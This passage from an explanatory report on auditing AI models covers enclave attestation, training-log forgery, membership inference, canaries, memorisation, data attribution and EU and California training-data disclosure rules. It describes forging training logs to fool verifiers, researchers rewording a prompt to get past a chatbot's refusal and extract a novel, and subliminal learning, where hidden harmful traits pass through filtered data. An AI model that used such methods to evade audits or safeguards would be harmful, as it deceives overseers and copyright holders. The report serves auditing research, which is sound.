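5. To serve customers, another enclave takes the statement from the log and loads the developer's model. It calculates the model's hash and stops if it differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a new signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

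As an optional first step for quantised models, an enclave performs the rounding itself and signs a statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version. People can then verify where the smaller model came from, but they still have to decide whether auditing it is a fair substitute for auditing the original. In the prototype, rounding lowered the Llama model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9 percent to 51.4 percent.

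The prototype was also slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which use ordinary processors. Running 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same type of processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor, the usual hardware for such models. They report the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor, but by their own prices that is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave. The ratio with the enclave is about 48.

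At 1.84 tokens per second, the enclave would take more than three and a half minutes to write a 400-token answer, which took the graphics processor two seconds. A bank could accept this delay for an audit that it runs once per version of the model, but hardly for every answer to every customer, as the fifth step requires. Most of the extra time comes from the lack of a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times once they can use graphics processors that support enclaves, but they did not build that version. They describe zero-knowledge proofs, the purely cryptographic alternative that ExpProof uses, as orders of magnitude slower.

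The signed statement covers the exchange between the enclave and whatever program contacted it. If that program is the bank's loan software, the loan officer still has to trust it to pass on the documents and the answer unchanged. The statement does not cover filters, databases and tools outside the enclave, so the auditor has to check them separately. It is also evidence only that a particular test produced a particular result, and does not show that the test was sound.

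Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype is Amazon. It designs the enclaves, holds the keys behind the signatures and runs the data centres. Customers of an unrelated bank may find that acceptable, but an auditor of one of Amazon's own models would be relying on the audited company's signature. Honest manufacturers also make mistakes. Researchers have broken several types of enclave from other companies by observing patterns in encrypted memory, sending malicious interrupts or giving the processor false information about where its memory is. The measurements include the version of the enclave's software, so people can reject versions with known flaws, but this does not protect against unreported flaws.

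Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which signature to trust. This makes the result harder to forge, since a forger would have to break every manufacturer's enclave to convince everyone. But each added manufacturer also gives a thief another way to steal the weights or the secret test questions, because breaking any one enclave is enough.

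## Why a trained model does not reveal where its data came from

A hash can confirm that a bank serves the model an auditor examined, but it does not show what the developer trained that model on. Provenance is the record of where data came from, how people obtained and changed it, and which models they trained on it. Suppose a newspaper suspects that the language model behind the bank's loan assistant was trained on the paper's articles. An auditor would have four separate questions to answer. Did the developer train on a particular article? What else did it train on? Where did it get the articles? Did it have permission to use them?

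An article's wording can leave traces in the weights, so the model offers some evidence of whether the developer trained on it. The weights contain nothing about where the developer got the article or whether it had permission. The reason is the rule by which training changes them:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla \ell(w_t; x_i).$$

At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which describes how the model's error on that example would respond to small changes in the weights. The program then averages the gradients and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. An article can affect the weights only through its content. A copy from a newspaper's licensed archive and a copy from a pirate site contain the same words, so they have the same gradient. This is why Alder, the lender with the licensed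 loan file, and Birch, the lender with the stolen one, ended up with identical models.

Training data sometimes includes its source, for example in a copyright notice, so a model may learn to connect an article with the newspaper that published it. But a pirated copy can carry the same notice, so this connection doesn't show which copy the model was trained on. Permission to use the article can also change after training, and the model's weights don't change when a licence expires.

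Finding out what else the developer trained on is difficult because even a perfect test for single documents would only cover the documents an auditor thought to try, and nobody can try every possible text.

### Forging a training log

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different sets of data can produce the same weights. They consider a company that has to delete a person's record and claims to have retrained its model without it. As proof, the company offers a training log, which lists the weights at every step and the batch of data used to compute the next weights. A verifier can repeat each step and compare the result with the log.

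A dishonest company can keep the old model and forge the log as follows.

1. It finds every step whose batch contains the deleted record.
2. For each of these steps, it draws many random batches from the rest of the data.
3. It calculates the weights that each of these batches would have produced from the same starting point.
4. It picks the batch whose result comes closest to the weights in the log and lists it in place of the real one.

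The log now describes training without the record, although the company has not changed a single weight. The verifier accepts a step from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$ with the listed batch $B'$ if

$$\lVert w_{t+1} - g(w_t, B')\rVert \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the training rule and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The verifier needs some tolerance because computers round numbers, and different machines may add them in a different order.

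Forging is possible because the training rule uses only the average gradient. In a model with one weight, two loan records with gradients of 3 and 1 have the same average as two others with gradients of 2.5 and 1.5, so either pair moves the weight equally far. A real network has a gradient for every weight, and an exact match in all of them is unlikely. But averages over large batches are all similar. If $\mu$ is the average result over all the data and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the results of single records vary, then

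$$\Pr\left[\lVert g(w,B) - \mu\rVert \geq \varepsilon\right] \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Making the batches 100 times larger therefore makes this bound 100 times smaller. Two large batches of the same kind of data will probably both be close to $\mu$, and so close to each other.

Thudi and colleagues tried the attack on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps produced weights that differed from the recorded ones by about $10^{-6}$. When the forger could use only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error was still below $10^{-4}$. The researchers describe these results as initial and acknowledge that some verification schemes may detect the attack.

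The forger replaces one step at a time and always starts from the true weights, so the errors do not add up. If somebody trained a new network from scratch on the forged batches, small differences could grow and lead to a different model. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that the final weights also stay close for simpler models with strongly convex error functions, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The substitute record does not have to resemble the original, but its gradient must stay close enough to the original's whenever the record appears in training. Neural networks generally do not have such error functions.

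### How well forgeries hold up

A forged log passes verification only if the verifier tolerates larger errors than honest recalculation produces. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much honest recalculations differ and compared this with the errors from forgeries. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, repeating a step on the same graphics card changed the weights by no more than about $10^{-6}$ in any of their four models. Replacing a whole batch left an error at least 10,000 times larger than the honest differences. With bfloat16, a faster but less precise number format, the error was still 100 times larger.

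Replacing a single record in a large batch is easier, because the other records stay the same. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, some of these forgeries had errors no larger than the honest ones. But a training run uses each record many times, and the forger has to succeed every time. Forgery quality varied widely over a run and was worst when the model still made large errors on the record, as it does early in training.

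Choosing the tolerance is hard because the differences between honest recalculations depend on the hardware. On one type of graphics card, recalculations for the digit-reading network differed by about $10^{-8}$. When Suliman and colleagues changed to another type of card, the difference was $10^{-6}$, even with a setting that makes calculations repeatable on one card. A verifier who set the tolerance at $10^{-8}$ would have accused an honest company of forgery. Teodora Baluta and colleagues have proposed accepting no error at all, which works if the verifier has the original hardware, software and random seeds. Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic as a general rule.

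A forger could also invent records that match the gradient more closely than any real record does. Dixit and colleagues calculate how rare such records are. For records with $d$ features, the volume of the set of substitutes that match a gradient to within $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $r$ counts the directions in which changing the record barely affects the gradient. In linear regression $r$ is 2, so with 20 features and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 this factor is $10^{-18}$. Nobody would find such a record by chance. A forger who constructs one will probably end up with odd data, which statistical tests could pick out. Forgers therefore face a dilemma, since real records leave too large an error and invented ones are likely to look unnatural.

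These results make training logs more trustworthy, but they do not help an auditor who has only the finished model and so cannot repeat the training steps. Even an accurate log lists the records used without establishing who had the right to use them.

### Testing whether a model learned from a document

Without a log, an auditor can still test whether the model behaves as if it had seen a document before. Researchers call this test membership inference, where a member is a document in the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that it can work with black-box access. They tested classifiers they had trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services. Their datasets included hospital discharge records, where merely being in the dataset can reveal something private.

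The simplest version uses the model's loss, which measures its error on the document. A language model's loss is low when it gives high probabilities to the words that come next. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) begins with a test that flags every document whose loss falls below some limit. But some documents are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. An unseen weather report full of stock phrases may have a lower loss than an unusual article from the training data.

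A better test compares two explanations for the loss. Let $H_0$ be the hypothesis that the developer trained without the document $x$, and $H_1$ that it trained with it. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid H_1)}{p(\ell \mid H_0)},$$

the probability density of the observed loss $\ell$ if the document was in the training set, divided by its density if it was not. To estimate both, the tester trains many reference models of the same type, some with the document and some without it, and records their losses.

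Suppose the reference models trained without an article have an average loss of 3.0 on it and those trained with it have an average of 2.8. In both groups the losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the audited model has a loss of 2.7, the ratio is

$$\exp\left(\frac{(2.7-3.0)^2-(2.7-2.8)^2}{2\times 0.2^2}\right) = e \approx 2.7.$$

The loss is 2.7 times as likely if the developer trained on the article as if it did not. An auditor who began with even odds should now think there is a 73 percent chance that the developer trained on the article.

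The tester flags a document when the ratio exceeds a chosen limit. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Raising the limit lowers both rates. To compare tests without fixing a limit, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

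### Weak results on language models

Several papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 on large language models, but many of these results were misleading because the researchers took members from before the developer stopped collecting data and non-members from after. Newer articles mention newer events, so a test can separate the two groups by their subject matter without detecting anything about training. When other researchers used members and non-members from the same source and period, most tests did little better than guessing.

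Those tests did not use reference models because training them takes too much compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined whether the tests failed because they lacked reference models. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, then ran LiRA, one of the strongest likelihood-ratio tests, with 128 reference models for each target.

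Among models trained on a typical amount of data in a single pass, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model had an AUC of 0.553. The test was more effective when models trained on the same data repeatedly. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

The test's answer for an individual document could change if the developer shuffled the training data differently. For many documents in the training data, the chance that the test would identify them was close to one half. Even among the 1,000 documents with the highest scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 287 were not in its training data.

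Hayes and colleagues knew the source of the data and the training method, and could train as many similar models as they needed. No outside auditor has such ideal conditions, and weaker tests on a commercial model are unlikely to do better. However, the models were small by current standards, and the results don't show a steady enough trend with size to allow a prediction for much larger models.

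### When few of the documents are members

In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, half of all candidate documents were members. An auditor may face a much smaller share. Suppose the newspaper submits 10,000 articles, of which the developer trained on 100. A test with a true-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent would produce

$$100 \times 0.10 = 10 \ \text{correct hits}, \qquad 9{,}900 \times 0.01 = 99 \ \text{false ones}.$$

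Only about 9 percent of the flagged articles would be in the training data. For most flagged articles to be in it, the test would need a false-positive rate below about 0.1 percent at the same true-positive rate.

Of the 1,000 highest-scoring documents, 713 were members and 287 were not. Because the test used equal numbers of members and non-members, scores this high are about 2.5 times as common among members. If only one in a hundred candidates had been a member, only about 2.4 percent of the documents with such scores would have been members.

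A newspaper can pool evidence across its articles. In dataset inference, the tester checks whether the model's average loss is lower on the whole collection than on comparable texts that the developer could not have had. Suppose training lowers the loss by an average of 0.02, and the difference in loss between an article and its comparison text has a standard deviation of 0.5. The effect is too small to detect in one article, but over 10,000 independent articles the standard error of the average difference falls to $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.005$, a quarter of the effect. However, if the newspaper's articles are 0.02 easier to predict than the comparison texts for reasons unrelated to training, a model that never trained on them would show the same average difference. Adding more articles reduces the random error but not this bias, so the wrong conclusion would look more certain.

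### Why nobody can establish the false-positive rate

This problem is central to the argument in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024). To convince a judge, the newspaper has to show that its test rarely accuses an innocent developer. For a test that flags an article when some measurement $T$ falls in a range $S$, the false-positive rate is

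$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\right],$$

where $D_0$ is the developer's training data without the article $x$. The probability is over models $f$ that the developer might have produced from this data. To estimate it, somebody would have to train such models. The newspaper does not know the rest of the data or the training method, and training even one large model would be too expensive.

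White-box access does not solve this, because it does not show how other models would have behaved. An auditor with the complete training data could in principle retrain the model without the article, but it would be easier to search the data for it.

Zhang and colleagues examine the substitutes researchers have proposed. One is to measure how often the test flags articles that the developer cannot have used, such as those published later. Even if the difference in dates did not matter, this would measure the wrong probability. Suppose half of all models trained without a particular article happened to have an unusually low loss on it, while no model had a low loss on any of the later articles. The false-positive rate estimated from the later articles would be zero, but the rate for this article would be 50 percent.

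Comparing articles published just before and just after the developer's cutoff date reduces the difference in dates between the two groups. But the cutoff date may be inaccurate, and it describes only the newest training data. A developer with a February cutoff may have last copied the newspaper's website the previous summer. The newspaper would then be testing January articles that are not in the training data, and it would have no suitable comparison for the older articles that are.

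Dataset inference can use unpublished drafts for comparison, but a finished article differs from its drafts in style and completeness, which already makes the comparison less fair. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data, the model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in a passage from the books, because it was trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages. A fair comparison would require a model trained on a copy of the web in which everyone had written about Leo Osborne instead.

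The argument is persuasive where a test has to serve as proof against a developer that keeps its data secret. An auditor with limited time could still use the test's scores to decide which records to request first, because a false hit would waste some effort without harming anyone.

A developer could answer such a test with a forged training log. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines how a model's owner might contest a claim that particular data was used in training. A log in which the disputed article never appears would be a strong reply, so whoever receives the log has to check whether it is forged.

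### Strings planted in advance

The newspaper can avoid the problem if it prepares before the developer collects the data. It generates a large set $\mathcal{X}$ of meaningless strings, picks one at random and hides it in the code of its web pages. Such a string is called a canary. After the developer releases the model, the newspaper ranks all the strings by the model's loss on them. If the developer never trained on the canary, its position in the ranking is pure chance, so the probability that it lands among the best $k$ is at most

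$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

If the newspaper chose the canary at random from 1,000 strings, a model that was not trained on it would rank it among the top ten no more than 1 percent of the time. The newspaper can work this out from its own random choice, without training another model.

The canary must be chosen truly at random, and it must not influence anything else in the training data. A name in a novel fails the second condition because reviews of the novel can repeat it, but people don't write about a meaningless string in a page's code. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which use a secret random key to make certain words slightly more common throughout a text. They cite work in which researchers detected a watermark in a model's behaviour when only 5 percent of its training text carried one.

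Canaries do not help with articles that are already online. Developers clean web pages before training and may remove the string without noticing it. A model may not learn a string it saw only once, so a poor ranking does not show that the developer left the page out. The newspaper also needs the probabilities the model assigns to text, which many chatbots do not provide. If another site copied the page with its hidden string, the newspaper could not tell from a positive result which site the developer took the page from.

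### Text that comes back word for word

If a model reproduces a long passage, that is stronger evidence that it was trained on the passage than a low loss would be. Even if a model predicted each word correctly half the time, it would produce a particular sequence of 50 words by chance only about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. The passage must be long, must not be predictable like a list of the months, and must not appear in the prompt.

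In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested whether 13 open-weight language models had memorised books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training. They gave each model short passages and calculated the probability that it would continue them word for word. Even the largest models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel and George Orwell's *1984*.

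Commercial chatbots have filters and training that discourage them from reciting books, but in January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported that they had extracted long passages from four of them. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They recovered 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but produced 95.8 percent after they found a wording that got past the refusal. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4 percent. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the models by how much they memorised.

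Failure to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the text was not in its training data. Hayes and colleagues examined the 713 training documents among their highest-scoring documents and could not extract any of them with a meaningful probability. Even the easiest one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success, because each attempt had only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. A text can influence a model enough for a statistical test to detect it, even if the model is unlikely to recite it.

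Extracting text from a model also doesn't show where the developer got that text. The model that reproduced *1984* must have trained on its words, but they could have come from a bought e-book, a pirate library or many quotations on different websites.

### Tracing an answer back to its training data

Training-data attribution is used to find the training documents that contributed to a given answer from the model. Barez and colleagues distinguish methods that search for matching text from methods that estimate influence.

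OLMoTrace, a text-matching method from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for long word-for-word matches with a model's answer. This is possible because the institute publishes that data. A match shows that the words occur in the training data, but not that the document containing them caused the answer.

Methods that estimate influence can also find training documents that share no wording with the answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translates an English text about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The most influential training documents include English sentences about celebrities paired with Chinese translations, which apparently taught the model to translate.

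A method called TracIn estimates influence from the training rule. One step of training on document $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(w_t;z)$. If the model's loss on the answer $a$ has the gradient $\nabla\ell(w_t;a)$, this step reduces that loss by roughly the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over several saved versions of the model:

$$\text{influence}(z,a) = \sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t;a)^{\top}\nabla\ell(w_t;z).$$

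A large positive value means that training on $z$ made the answer more likely. Influence functions need only the final model. They estimate how its weights would change if $z$ counted slightly more in training, and then how this change would affect the answer:

$$\text{influence}(z,a) = -\nabla M(a)^{\top}\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z).$$

Here $M$ measures how likely the model is to give the answer, for example as the logarithm of the answer's probability, so a large positive value again means that training on $z$ made the answer more likely. The matrix $G$ describes how much the model's results on all its training data change when its weights change, and the small number $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. For a language model, $G$ is far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. Barez and colleagues warn that approximation errors can accumulate, and that results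 differ between training runs that use the same data in a different order.

Even without these errors, the formulas need the document $z$, so an auditor can rank only the documents that the developer has handed over. If the developer leaves out the newspaper's articles, some other document will come first, and the ranking will look just as complete. The auditor could insert one of the newspaper's articles into the formula, but this would not reveal whether the developer had trained on it. The formula produces a number for any text, including text written after the model was trained, and a high number means only that training on the text would have made the answer more likely.

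Attribution also cannot separate a licensed copy from a stolen one, because their identical gradients give them identical scores.

### Traits in harmless-looking data

Besides raising questions of permission, the source of the data can affect how a model behaves. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they call subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write thousands of sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. Then they trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences. When they asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl in more than 60 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent before training.

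Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become malicious after training on insecure code, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the students' training data. Even so, some of the students' answers to ordinary questions endorsed violence. Language models did not reliably find the hidden trait in the data when the researchers asked them to look for it.

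A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights $w_0$, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\delta$, so that its weights are $w_0+\delta$. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to imitate these outputs, reducing the squared difference, its weights change by

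$$\Delta w = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta w = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student moves towards the teacher's change whenever the two models' outputs differ, and it never moves away from it. This holds for inputs on any subject, including numbers and program code. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, which also covers a single small step. Their proof does not guarantee that a trait will survive a long training run, but their experiments show that it can.

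The calculation depends on both models starting with the same weights. In the experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The same file of numbers can therefore pass on a trait to one model but not to another. To assess the risk, an auditor has to know which model wrote the file and which model the developer trained on it, and cannot learn either from the numbers.

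## Records and proofs of what a model was trained on

A developer normally knows which files it trained a model on and how it got them, because its own staff collected the files and ran the training. An auditor needs this information in a form that is hard to falsify. A written description is the easiest evidence to provide, but the auditor has to take it on trust. The auditor can get stronger evidence by inspecting the files, repeating parts of the training, or checking a mathematical proof that the training took place as described.

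### Datasheets and licence labels

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that the makers of every dataset publish a datasheet answering standard questions about why they made the dataset, how they collected its contents and what people may use it for. Model cards are similar documents for trained models, but many developers do not write them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. In that analysis, only 44.2 percent of the models had a model card, and the cards differed widely in structure and content.

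A datasheet takes little more than time to write, and an auditor can use it to decide whom to contact and which contracts to request. But it records only what the makers claim, and even honest claims can be wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace datasets to their sources, found that popular hosting sites often listed no licence for a dataset, or a different licence from the one its creators had chosen.

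Developers often build new datasets from older ones, so these errors accumulate. If a collection combines ten datasets and each independently has a 10 percent chance of a wrong label, the chance that all ten labels are right is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent.

A correct label can also go out of date. In 2024 the same group reported that many websites had begun to forbid crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, from collecting text for AI. An auditor therefore needs to know when the developer copied a page and what the site's terms were at the time.

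### The EU training-data summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025), the requirement covers open-source models. A provider that continues to train a model after releasing it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if there is a material change.

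Providers fill in a six-page template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The first section identifies the provider and the model and describes the types of data in general terms. The second covers public datasets, private datasets, material copied from websites, user data and synthetic data, which AI models generate. The third covers the limits copyright holders can place on text and data mining, and the removal of illegal content.

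The template requires less detail than an auditor would want. Maynard reports in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that providers choose one of three ranges for the amount of text, divided at 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, falls in the same top range as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises these broad ranges. The organisation had proposed a template with precise figures for the size and composition of each dataset.

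Planas Bou (2025) reports in *Europa abre la puerta a nuevas demandas contra los gigantes* that providers have to list the most relevant domain names for the websites they crawled. A large newspaper might find its domain there but not a list of its articles, and a small site might not appear at all. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly but will not check whether the provider used a particular work. A copyright holder who goes to court still has to prove that the developer used the work.

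### How developers have filled it in

Blankvoort's group turned the template into 242 checks of whether a summary is clear, complete, consistent, correct, accessible and easy to understand. An exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reports that four of them passed and that Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus model received straight A's. The group found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although the duty already applied. It argues that well-funded companies should be able to do what small research teams had managed.

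More summaries appeared around the start of enforcement in August. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, graded most of them C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which dated version they had used, so nobody could look up the pages. No provider listed the websites it had crawled itself, although the template includes an explicit request for them. Some wording was noncommittal, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content.

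By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and had graded 64. A summary from the small developer Pleias received an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. All six graded summaries from OpenAI received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

The lab also listed 46 models that it believed should have a summary but couldn't find one for. This number is preliminary and depends partly on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, but the lab found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is only a modified version of Luna, OpenAI may not need to publish a second one.

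The grades measure the quality of the documents. The lab does not have the companies' training data, so a detailed but false summary could receive a good grade.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks had to provide a summary and explain how they comply with copyright law (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

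If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. That would do little to establish where a developer got its files, because the weights do not show this. The Commission is also considering changes to copyright law. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists several options from a consultation that closed in November, including record-keeping duties, independent audits and a presumption that a developer used a work unless the developer can show otherwise. The presumption would help a newspaper that cannot prove from the model alone that the developer used its articles.

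### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets since 1 January 2026. The law covers systems made available to the public since January 2022. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the 12 kinds of information the summary must contain. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected the data.

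Some of these items are useful to an auditor because they directly concern permission. But a developer that licensed one dataset and copied a hundred others could truthfully write that its data includes licensed material. The law doesn't define how detailed the summary must be, and no official guidance on this existed when it took effect. In December 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California over the law, arguing among other things that it would force the company to give up trade secrets.

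*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares data summaries with nutrition labels and argues that lawmakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A summary that is useful to customers may still be poor audit evidence. Knowing that a developer trained on "news websites" might help a customer choose between two chatbots, but it would not help an auditor decide whether the developer had permission to use a particular newspaper's archive.

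### Inspecting the data and the logs

An auditor with outside-the-box access can search the training data for the newspaper's articles. Searching for distinctive sentences works better than comparing hashes of whole articles, because cleaning a web page changes its hash. A match shows that the article is in the developer's files, but an article the search doesn't find may still have been in files that the developer did not hand over.

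The developer's records can show how a file changed before training. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) lists the records a developer should keep. For data, these include the source, the method and date of collection, each processing step, and who carried it out. For the model, they include the code, the settings and the logs of each training run. Common tools automatically record versions of datasets and models, but Vonderhaar and colleagues used a more flexible logging library because they found that these tools do not handle details such as processing steps well.

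Researchers tested whether training records are sufficient by training a simple linear model and then following its records in Microsoft Excel. They removed the same empty entries, rescaled the same column and got the same fitted line. A bank could repeat the training of a small credit model this way for almost nothing, but repeating the whole training of a large language model would be far too expensive.

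The records in this experiment come from commands that the developer adds to its own program, one to log the training data and another to log the test data. If a developer trains on another file and leaves out the command for it, the record will still look complete. An auditor can check for omissions by comparing the record with invoices from data suppliers, the crawler's logs and the storage system's access logs. This takes more staff time, but a developer would have to falsify several independent records consistently to hide the file.

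### Re-running parts of the training

An auditor can also test whether training on the files produced the weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls a procedure for this a "proof of training data".

1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of every record in the dataset. It hashes all these values together with a random number of its choice to produce a seed.
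2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which the records appear in training.
3. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after each segment of the data.
4. The developer gives the auditor a transcript consisting of the data, the code, the settings and all the checkpoints.
5. The auditor recalculates the seed, runs some inexpensive tests on every segment and repeats the training of a few segments.

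The first two steps protect against the forged logs that Thudi and colleagues described, in which the forger swaps one batch for another with a similar effect. Under Choi and colleagues' procedure, the developer cannot choose the batches, because the dataset determines their order. Removing one record changes the seed and reorders all the others, and the new order would not match the checkpoints.

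To check a segment, the auditor starts from the checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the listed data and compares the result $\hat W_i$ with the developer's next checkpoint $W_i$. The segment passes if

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\right)} < \varepsilon.$$

The top of the fraction is the distance between the two results, and the bottom is the average distance the weights moved during the segment. A value of 0.01 means the results differ by 1 percent of that movement. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ has to allow for the hardware differences Suliman and colleagues measured.

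Suppose the developer misreported 2 percent of the segments and the check always recognises a misreported one. If the auditor picks segments at random, the probability of catching at least one is

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\% \quad\text{with 50 checks}, \qquad 1-0.98^{150}\approx 95\% \quad\text{with 150}.$$

The auditor must keep the choice of segments secret until the developer has handed over the checkpoints or their hashes. Otherwise, the developer could make sure those segments are correct.

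If the run has 1,000 equal segments, checking 50 of them takes 5 percent of the original computation and checking 150 takes 15 percent. Dividing the run into 10,000 segments reduces these shares to 0.5 and 1.5 percent, but the developer then has to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, 10,000 checkpoints take up 160 terabytes.

Shorter segments do not help if the developer used all the undeclared data in one place. If only one segment is false, checking 50 segments gives a 5 percent chance of finding it among 1,000 and a 0.5 percent chance among 10,000.

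### Cheaper tests and how to evade them

Re-running a segment is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a test that the auditor could afford to run on all of them. They found that a model remembers its most recent training data especially well. For a record $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they measure memorisation as

$$M(d,W) = \text{average loss on held-back records} - \text{loss on } d.$$

Suppose that before the model trains on segment 7, its loss is 3.0 on both that segment's records and the held-back records. If the loss at the next checkpoint is 2.9 on segment 7 and still 3.0 on the held-back records, memorisation has risen from 0 to 0.1. A rise at the point where the developer claims to have trained on segment 7 is evidence that the model did train on at least some of the records listed for that segment.

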